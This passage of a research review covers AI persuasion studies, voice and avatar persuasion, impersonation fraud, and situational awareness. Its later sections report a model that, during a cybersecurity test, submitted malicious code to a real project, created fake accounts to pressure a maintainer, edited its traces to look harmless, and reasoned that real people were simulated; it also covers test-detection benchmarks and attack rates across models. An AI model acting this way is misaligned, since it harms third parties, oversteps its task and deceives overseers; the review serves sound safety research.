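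The two main results may not conflict. Suppose opinions scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 18 points, as in the worked example in the first section. The average gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found is then 0.024 standard deviations, or an increase in the odds of roughly 4%. That lies inside the corrected interval of Salvi and colleagues. By the same conversion, their central estimate of 49% would be a gain of about 4 points, nine times as large. With only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, their experiment is too small to distinguish between these two gains.

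If the difference is real, the design of the debates could explain it. Participants argued for a side chosen at random, so GPT-4 could learn little about their beliefs from what they typed. A profile could therefore add more information than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which people gave their own views over about seven turns. Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right arguments matters more when a persuader has room for only a few, because one that can make 25 claims will probably include the right one anyway. GPT-4's writing style hardly changed when it had personal data, and the researchers suspect that the data changed which issues it raised.

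The kind of decision may matter even more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. They assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking. The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately. One matched the AI's style to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. The other connected each argument to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income, household or preference for security.

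Tailoring to participants' circumstances raised the number who changed their ranking from 42 of 120 (35.0%) to 71 of 120 (59.2%). It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching style to personality had no reliable effect on the rankings, although participants noticed it. "Personalisation" therefore covers at least two techniques with very different effects.

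| Study | Personal data supplied | What the model had without it | Limits on its arguments | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Text in which the listener argued an assigned side | One or two sentences per stage | Odds 49% higher, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, plus nine other items in later experiments | Whatever the listener said in about seven turns | Could add many new facts | 0.43 points |
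| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | The listener's ranking and reasons | Same company facts and sequence in all conditions | 24 more people in 100 changed their ranking |

The gains in the last column use different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable. But the investment task had several features that should favour personalisation. The AI could not introduce new facts, which left framing as its main tool. Age and income also bear much more directly on which investment suits a person than on whether students should wear uniforms. And few participants could have had long-standing views on three anonymous companies. The investment study is much smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues', so its exact numbers may not hold up, but it makes it hard to defend a general claim that personal data is useless.

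It also raises a concern about how the AI used the data. The researchers had fixed the AI's ranking in advance, so it would have cited the same person's income or age in support of whichever ranking it was given. The advice sounded as if it were based on the listener's circumstances, but those circumstances had played no part in the recommendation. Participants reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the personalised AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so a company that relied on such ratings could miss the effect.

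### Memory over several days

Outside experiments, people return to the same chatbot and tell it more about themselves. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model received a summary of an intake survey for one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and neither for a third.

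After the first day, people in both personalised groups reported taking up less advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them too soon. However, the memory group's model had no memories on the first day, only the instruction to personalise, which the survey group's model had too. The researchers acknowledge in a note that this instruction alone could explain the lower uptake in both groups. The survey group's uptake later rose faster than the control group's and largely caught up.

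Disclosure of personal details also rose faster among people talking to the model with memory. Over the five days, they averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, a model's memory leads people to disclose more, and its advantage could grow over months. The study did not test for this long-term effect, and it measured responses to helpful advice rather than to a model arguing for a fixed position.

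### A game about hidden minds

A persuader needs theory of mind, an understanding of what other people think and want, to make use of facts about a listener. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that Sally looks in the basket. LLMs can answer many such questions, but knowing that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to answer correctly. Persuasion is harder because it requires planning how to change what someone believes.

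*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may like, dislike or be indifferent to. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. In each game, the target starts out preferring one of the other two proposals, and would prefer the remaining one if it knew all nine effects. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular effects and withhold others.

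In an invented example, a town is choosing between a covered market, a pedestrian street and a wider road. The target likes trade and clean air, and doesn't care about parking. The persuader wants the market.

| Proposal | Trade | Clean air | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Better (hidden from target) | No change | Worse |
| Pedestrian street | Better (hidden from target) | Better (hidden from target) | Worse |
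| Wider road | Better | Worse (hidden from target) | Better |

A proposal gains one point for each improvement the target likes and loses one for each deterioration in something the target likes. Unknown effects count as zero.

| What the target knows | Market | Pedestrian street | Wider road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | Wider road |
| Also that the market helps trade | 1 | 0 | 1 | Tie |
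| Also that the road worsens the air | 1 | 0 | 0 | Market |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | Pedestrian street |

The persuader should therefore mention the market's trade and the road's pollution, and say nothing about the pedestrian street. This plan depends on what the target knows and values. If the target cared only about parking, neither fact would help.

In one condition, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values. In the other, it had to find them out by asking. Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader draws n of the nine facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

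P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that the remaining draws include both helpful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n is 6. Drawing fewer facts tends to miss a helpful one, and drawing more tends to reveal a harmful one.

### Persuading without reading minds

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in three experiments. In the first, the target was a bot that strictly followed the scoring rule. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers gave them. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

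| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the bot, o3 was excellent at choosing facts when it was shown the target's mental state, but no better than chance when it wasn't. When the mental state was hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Asking less and revealing more was a poor strategy because the wrong fact could lose the argument.

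The same habit worked when o3 was persuading people. When the targets had assigned values and o3 couldn't see their state of mind, it asked fewer than one question in every two games, yet it won 51% of them. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the target's state of mind was visible, so for the hidden games we can safely conclude only that o3 did at least about as well as people. The third experiment also provides limited evidence, since o3's 94% comes from 18 games and the researchers excluded more than half of all games, mostly because targets' first choices didn't match their estimated values.

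Moore and colleagues then checked how the bot would have responded to the information o3 gave people in the second experiment. In the hidden games, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time, so something other than a well-chosen set of facts must have persuaded the people.

One reason is that people are more obliging than the bot. In the town example, one fact about the market produces a tie. The bot breaks ties by keeping its original choice, but a person may switch to the proposal the persuader evidently wants, since they lose nothing by it. People also volunteer what they know and care about, so a persuader needs to ask less. Neither explanation implies that o3 tricked anyone, and people in the second experiment almost never made a choice that served their assigned values worse than the bot's would have. In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people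 valued. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

In these results, o3 could persuade people but showed no sign of planning with theory of mind. Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a model understands people's minds, and a model that fails a theory-of-mind test may still persuade people well. This fits the earlier evidence on claim density, since a model can give people plenty of information without knowing much about what they think.

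Understanding the listener may still help. In games where people used their own values, o3 won 43% of the time when it had to find those values out and 94% when it could see them. The difference loses statistical significance when the researchers relax their exclusion rules, but it is what one would expect if the right personal information is valuable. A list of what someone knows and wants in the decision at hand is far more useful than their age or party.

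The failure against the bot also has several possible causes. o3 may lack a model of other minds, be poor at planning several steps ahead, or cope badly with a partner that breaks the normal habits of conversation. The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, so its 6% is weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Planning what others will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tested somewhat newer models on a related skill. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. For instance, the goal might be for Olivia to believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combined up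 to three such goals, or required one character to hold a belief about another's belief.

The study tested six models on 600 tasks, 440 of which involved creating at least one false belief. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and reported who believed what.

| Participant | Created the required false beliefs | Answered all questions correctly |
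|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Humans | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Two older Claude models almost never created a false belief. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human participants, although its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel or a military base. The human benchmark is rough because it comes from 40 people who used a drag-and-drop display and had passed two practice tasks.

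Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions best but was the weakest of these four models at acting on the same kind of knowledge, so the questions alone would have been misleading. This supports Moore and colleagues' complaint that tests in which a model only watches a scene don't show whether it can influence one. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging for safety. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, so this result is less reassuring about stronger models.

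GPT-5's success doesn't show whether it has overcome o3's main weakness. Slater and colleagues' characters went wherever the model sent them and believed exactly what they saw, so the model never had to ask anyone what they thought. In that respect, the task resembles the version of MindGames in which the persuader can see what the target thinks, where o3 already did well. A newer model would have to do well in the version where this information is hidden to show that it can find out what a reluctant listener thinks and plan around it. Even then, the skill might add little in ordinary conversation, where people tend to say what they want without being asked.

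## Voice, images and video

Nearly all the persuaders described so far communicated in writing. Many current models, which developers call multimodal, can also take in and produce speech, pictures and video. The term covers three abilities: receiving more than text from the listener, sending more than text back, and imitating a particular person.

A microphone can pick up hesitation or irritation, and a camera can show the model a tired face or a hospital waiting room. These inputs work like personalisation because they give the model information the user never typed. A model that detects a sigh could switch to a different argument.

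A model can produce a synthetic voice, a picture, or an avatar (an animated figure that appears to speak). A voice or a face may make the exchange feel more like meeting a person, which could hold attention and build trust. A picture can also look like evidence. A photograph of a flooded street seems to prove that the street flooded in a way that a written claim does not.

A model that copies a real person's voice or face can exploit the trust people already have in that person. Someone who would ignore a stranger's request for money may send it at once if the caller sounds like their daughter.

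A video call with a celebrity's avatar differs from a typed chat in several ways at once. If the call persuades people more, the cause could be the camera, the voice, the face or the celebrity. To find out which, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

### How speech limits the number of claims

Speech could also make an AI less persuasive, because talking is slow. In the 2026 contest against human persuaders, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation, in messages totaling roughly 1,900 words. At 150 words a minute, saying all that aloud would take nearly 13 minutes, and the median conversation lasted only 14. A reader can also skim a long message or reread a difficult part, which is much harder with speech.

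In an experiment by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (*The AI's Poker Face*, 2026), 452 people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The conversations averaged 10.4 minutes and 1,310 words, a word count that seems to include both speakers. If GPT-4o spoke two-thirds of the words, it said about 870 per conversation.

How many claims would fit into 870 words depends on how tightly the model talks. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 contest made about one claim every 52 words, which would give 17 claims. The version with short messages made one about every 29 words, which would give 30. At the earlier estimate of 2.6 pp for each doubling of claims, the cost of speaking would be

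2.6 × log2(37 ÷ 17) ≈ 2.9 pp, or 2.6 × log2(37 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.8 pp

The loss could therefore be considerable or small. Both figures are rough because the 2.6-point estimate comes from typed conversations and may not hold for speech.

A spoken contest would slow the AI down and speed human persuaders up. The elite debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, and people can talk several times faster than that. The AI's lead might therefore shrink even if hearing a voice did not itself affect listeners.

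### Video and listening with human speakers

Research on human speakers gives some idea of what a voice and a face add. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political videos with transcripts of the same material. People found the videos substantially more believable, but the videos were only slightly better at changing attitudes and intentions. These results are compatible because a viewer can be quite sure that a politician said something and still disagree with it.

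A face-to-face persuader can also show that they are listening. Many researchers and campaigners expect this to help, because it might make people less defensive, encourage them to think, and improve their opinion of the persuader. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested this in video conversations in *Listen for a change?*. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, adding high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make the conversations more persuasive. European Friends of the Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* reports that listening improved the connection between the speakers, and suggests that what people say, particularly personal stories, may matter more than how they say it.

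Hackenburg and colleagues cite both studies as reasons to doubt that people would do much better against AI if they could use their voices and faces. The listening study is weaker evidence for this, since everyone in it was already on video. If their findings apply to AI, the studies also suggest that a voice and a face would add little to an AI's persuasiveness. But an AI can use a voice in ways a person can't, such as speaking to each listener in a different voice.

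### AI on the telephone

*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a Brigham Young University experiment in which AI agents held live phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, but each spoke in a randomly assigned male- or female-sounding voice. Earlier research had found gender gaps in political persuasion but couldn't explain them, because men and women tend to differ in how they argue as well as how they sound. Using the same prompt for both voices removes most of the difference in argument.

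Male- and female-sounding voices were equally persuasive on average. Only the female-sounding voices were less persuasive when used to argue for political positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. If half the calls used each voice and opinions had a standard deviation of 18 points on a 100-point scale, as in the worked example in the first section, the interval around the average difference would extend only about 1.1 points either way. A large overall advantage for either voice is therefore unlikely.

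The agents' words may still have differed somewhat, because people may have replied differently to a female-sounding voice and the agent would then have responded to those replies. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of the voice, including any change it caused in the conversation, and this total is what matters to a campaign. A campaign that uses AI could avoid the penalty by choosing a voice for each message, which a human canvasser can't do.

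The experiment can't show whether a voice persuades better than text, because every participant heard a voice. The same result for both voices would be equally likely whether both were five points more persuasive than text or five points less.

Frantzi and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, but it shows that spoken conversations can change opinions. Participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4o then argued for one of these two views or discussed the topic without an assigned position. The researchers told it to maintain its position if tenable but did not tell it to persuade anyone. The control group recorded their own views aloud.

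| GPT-4o's assigned position | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| Too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |

On a 100-point scale, the largest shift would be 9.6 points, similar to the effects of many typed conversations. But the topic, instructions and participants all differ from those in the text experiments, so the similarity is weak evidence of how much a voice adds to persuasion.

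The difference between the two assigned positions is more informative, because GPT-4o spoke aloud in both. It introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism has gone too far. It also hedged and changed the subject more when arguing "too far". It addressed the reasons given by participants who disagreed with its position only 24.5% of the time when arguing "too far", compared with 82.7% when arguing "not far enough". These are correlations, and good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, as Frantzi and colleagues point out. Still, the differences suggest that the content of the arguments mattered a great deal.

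GPT-4o's manner seems to have mattered less. It flattered participants or avoided seriously challenging them in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the condition. People in these conversations felt more persuaded and more in agreement with it, but their opinions did not change more than in other conversations. This fits the result on nonjudgmental listening, which improved the connection without increasing persuasion.

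OpenAI's 2024 GPT-4o system card compared the persuasiveness of AI and human voices. Among more than 3,800 Americans, spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted political opinions 65% as much as conversations with people did. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people. By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text than skilled people were. The reversal may be due to newer models, or people may compete better with AI when they can speak. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model in both formats.

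### Speech and avatars against text

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) directly compared a text chatbot with talking avatars in an experiment with 576 Americans. Participants chose between two products in each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price, one with less packaging. Most then discussed sustainability with an AI for at least five minutes, either by typing to an ordinary chatbot or by speaking with an avatar that looked and sounded like a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A control group had no conversation. Everyone then chose again.

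| AI | Extra low-packaging choices out of four, compared with no conversation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whale avatar | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| Greta Thunberg avatar | 0.61 | 0.34 to 0.88 |
| Emma Watson avatar | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

The best-controlled comparison is between the avatar of an unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary persona and used the same facts. The avatar led by 0.40 of the four choices, or 10 percentage points (interval 0.10 to 0.67 choices). Participants rated the two as equally credible on average, so greater credibility doesn't explain the gap.

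Talking to an avatar did not detectably increase people's willingness to donate, willingness to share climate information or support for climate policy compared with having no conversation. Only the whale avatar produced a statistically significant improvement in general environmental attitudes over no conversation. About two months later, people assigned to the whale still made more low-packaging choices than the control group. But only half the participants returned, some had talked to their AI again, and the whale was not significantly better than the other avatars.

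This is the best evidence that a speaking avatar can persuade better than text, but the text chatbot was a weak baseline. It had no effect on choices, whereas text chatbots in other experiments have repeatedly persuaded people. The instructions probably explain much of this. All the AIs had to keep their turns short, and could mention one comparison about refillable packaging but give other figures only when asked. That removed the main advantage of text, which is room for many facts. An avatar might well be less persuasive than a text chatbot that could use them. The choices were also hypothetical. The avatar conditions added a face, a synthetic voice and spoken replies all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

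*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between text, voice and a talking avatar. Its 92 participants spent about seven minutes with an AI that played an older version of themselves, and the avatar had an aged version of the participant's face. All three formats made people feel more connected to their future selves than a neutral voice chatbot did. However, with about 23 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage for the avatar. The result also concerns how connected people felt to their future selves, which is different from whether they would accept someone else's argument.

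In a smaller test in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 24 people who spoke with an AI by audio were more persuaded than a control group. They could also read a live transcript, so the test didn't isolate the effect of voice. The persuading model received their speech only as text, so it couldn't have used their tone.

### Keeping people talking

A voice might also matter by keeping people in the conversation. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives the instructions for the two voices, which differed in more than sound. The engaging one had to be "delightful,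 spirited, and captivating" and reflect the user's emotions, while the neutral one had to be formal and efficient.

People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which is 42% longer than with text. The trial did not measure persuasion, and longer sessions don't necessarily contain more argument, because listening takes longer than reading. But a persuader has more chances to answer people's objections when they stay longer.

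After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. These advantages faded with heavy use. The adjustment is also questionable, because voice changed how long people used the chatbot. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, warn that adjusting for something the treatment changed spoils the comparison created by random assignment. They describe the trial as finding no significant effect of voice or text on loneliness. The trial is therefore poor evidence that voices make people either more or less attached to an AI.

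Hamada and Gu have built a tool that adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant's voice or how it generates replies. Researchers could use it to isolate the effect of the face by randomly showing some people a moving avatar and others none. Hamada and Gu have not yet measured this effect.

Even less is known about whether hearing or seeing the listener makes a model more persuasive. The experiment with the engaging voice came closest to testing this, but it changed the voice's tone, instructions and responses to emotion all at once. None of these experiments tested persuasive still images either. In March 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) listed audio, video and image inputs among the things Google DeepMind still planned to study. Until someone runs such tests, there is no good basis for estimating the voice-and-images term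 in the sum from the first section.

### Impersonation

In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's experiment, the avatars of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson did not lead to significantly more low-packaging choices than the unnamed woman. The researchers told participants in advance that the figures were AI simulations without the real people's endorsement, and they gave the avatars a deliberately animated look. An impersonator hides that the figure is fake and relies on that deception to make the request work, so the result does not show that imitating a famous person is harmless.

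In early 2024, fraudsters used a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues to deceive an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. The fraud depended on the employee believing that the instruction came from people entitled to give it, rather than on the strength of an argument. A single case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

The finding that people find video more believable than text matters more here than video's small effect on political attitudes. Wittenberg told MIT News that researchers needed to understand how people process political video before they could find ways to combat deepfakes (synthetic recordings that imitate real people). However, her experiments compared video with text, not real footage with fake.

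None of the persuasion experiments above measured whether people can recognise a cloned voice or face. Asking people to sort real recordings from fake ones would only partly answer that question. They would know that some recordings are fake, so they may listen more carefully than they would to an unexpected call. But they would also lack clues that an actual call might provide, such as an odd request or an unfamiliar number.

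Voice cloning could cause large losses even if almost everyone detects it. Suppose criminals call 10,000 parents with clones of their children's voices, and 98% recognise the fraud or hang up. If a quarter of the other 200 each send $2,000, the criminals collect $100,000. Only 50 of the 10,000 parents have paid, an effect of 0.5 percentage points, which would look unimportant in an opinion experiment. Counting victims and losses is therefore a better way to measure the danger of impersonation.

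## Situational awareness

A model's situational awareness includes knowing that it is an AI, who it is talking to, what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and whether the exchange is real use or a test. It differs from theory of mind, which concerns what another person knows and wants. A model can have some of this knowledge without the rest. For example, a customer-service chatbot may correctly describe itself as a language model but be wrong about whether it can issue a refund.

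### Who needs to know the situation

A model that pursues a goal through people has to know whom it depends on and what they can see. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, to get a report published by Friday, but an editor refuses to approve it. To manipulate the editor, the agent first has to work out that the editor can publish the report and that it can't do so itself. A lie about a deadline from the legal department will fail if the editor can see that department's calendar, and it may get the agent shut down if a manager reads all its messages.

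*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) lists situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind as prerequisites for a model to manipulate the staff of the company that runs it.

A model that a user has told to argue for something needs much less situational awareness. In the survey experiments, the instructions named the issue and the side to take, and the listener was already in the chat. The model didn't have to find out whose approval it needed, and it could still argue its side even if it mistook the listener for another computer program. It also had little reason to hide its purpose, since warning listeners made no detectable difference in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

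Situational awareness probably matters more for manipulation that a model starts on its own than for persuasion that a user requests. The two can overlap. For example, a user might tell an agent to raise money and let it decide whom to approach and what to tell them. The user has requested the persuasion, but the agent needs to know a good deal about its own situation to do it.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a model's situational awareness and measures the effect on human listeners. The situational-awareness term in the first section's sum therefore has no estimate, and the evidence below is indirect.

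### How well models recognise a test

Researchers have concentrated on one part of situational awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. An earlier benchmark, the 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset, covered seven components, and this ability was only one of them.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another.

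They summarised the results with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Newer models have come out since, so 0.89 is unlikely to be the current limit.

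These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked, not whether it would wonder about a test unprompted or change its behaviour if it did. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, which assumes that models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. The scores also depend partly on writing style. Every model that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude models more like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

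Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports such mentions in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These counts can be far too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### Test labels and GPT-4o

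One small exploratory test adapted the method of *It's the Thought that Counts* to test directly whether the setting changes a model's attempts to persuade. GPT-4o gave a simulated user its opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety research. A second copy of GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed "strategic persuasion", defined as steering the user towards the choice that favoured AI over safety.

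Each decision appeared in four versions. Two represented deployment, meaning real use. One of these had no added context, and in the other the model was told that its judgement would shape European regulation. In the remaining two, the model was told that it was taking part in a test, which was a persuasion study in one version and an AI safety benchmark in the other.

GPT-4o attempted strategic persuasion less often in the deployment versions than in the test versions (p = 0.028). The test was designed to detect the opposite pattern, in which a model hides its aims by behaving better when it thinks someone is checking. GPT-4o may have treated the tests as role-play without consequences. A simpler possibility is that the words "persuasion study" suggested that persuasion was wanted.

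The result is weak evidence either way. Each version had a single run of 20 decisions, so a few different verdicts could remove the difference. Telling a model that it is being tested also isn't the same as the model working this out on its own. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models always behave better when they are being tested.

### The July 2026 incident

A much more serious case arose by accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

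UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure one of the maintainers, who decide which changes the project accepts. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* makes clear that nobody had told the model either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but it also behaved deceptively in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model can start manipulating people to finish an ordinary task, but it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. It is evidence of propensity rather than capability, since the maintainer wasn't persuaded.

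The model researched the maintainers, tried to influence the person whose approval it needed, and, after someone publicly challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This fits the argument that manipulation depends on knowing who has power over the outcome and what they can see. Yet the model also described its targets, who were real people, as "personas" belonging to the test, so it was either mistaken about whether they were real or misstated it.

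### Telling the model that the person was real

If the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the run just before the model submitted its code. The researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added clues or statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator produced the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

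The additions did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers asked it about the attack separately, with about four additions in place, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond the task. It could therefore assess its situation correctly when asked and still continue the attack.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. For this model, an explicit instruction was a much stronger restraint than facts about its situation, although three failures after such a plain instruction are still worrying.

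The model's explanations were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

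The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no detailed information about that training, so the cause is uncertain. But the pattern makes a model's own account of its situation poor evidence of what drives its behaviour.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

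### How awareness distorts propensity tests

Situational awareness can make a propensity test understate or overstate how often a model manipulates people. If the model treats the situation as a possible test of its conduct, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is. If it treats the people and tools as fake, and its actions as having no consequences, it may behave unusually badly and look more dangerous than it is.

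The measured rate is an average over these states:

measured rate = t × (rate when it suspects a conduct test) + s × (rate when it thinks nothing is real) + (1 − t − s) × (rate when it takes the situation as real)

Here t is the share of runs in which the model suspects a conduct test, and s is the share in which it thinks the situation is simulated, assuming that it never suspects both. Suppose three models all manipulate people in 20% of the situations they take as real, 2% of those they suspect are conduct tests, and 40% of those they think are simulated.

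| Hypothetical model | Suspects a conduct test (t) | Thinks nothing is real (s) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20.2% |
| B | 70% | 10% | 9.4% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 32.2% |

Model C looks more than three times as manipulative as model B, although they would behave identically with people they believed to be real.

Järviniemi and colleagues may have encountered both biases in a larger test. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The test measured attacks, not just manipulation, but the stages before delivery included creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer.

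| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tools were returning fabricated results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

Among the OpenAI models, attacks and statements about fabricated results became more common together, so some of the increase in attacks could come from models correctly recognising that nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously. The attacks broke the rules of the task even if everything was fake, and in the July incident Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated. A model can make that mistake in ordinary use too. Järviniemi and colleagues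 report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

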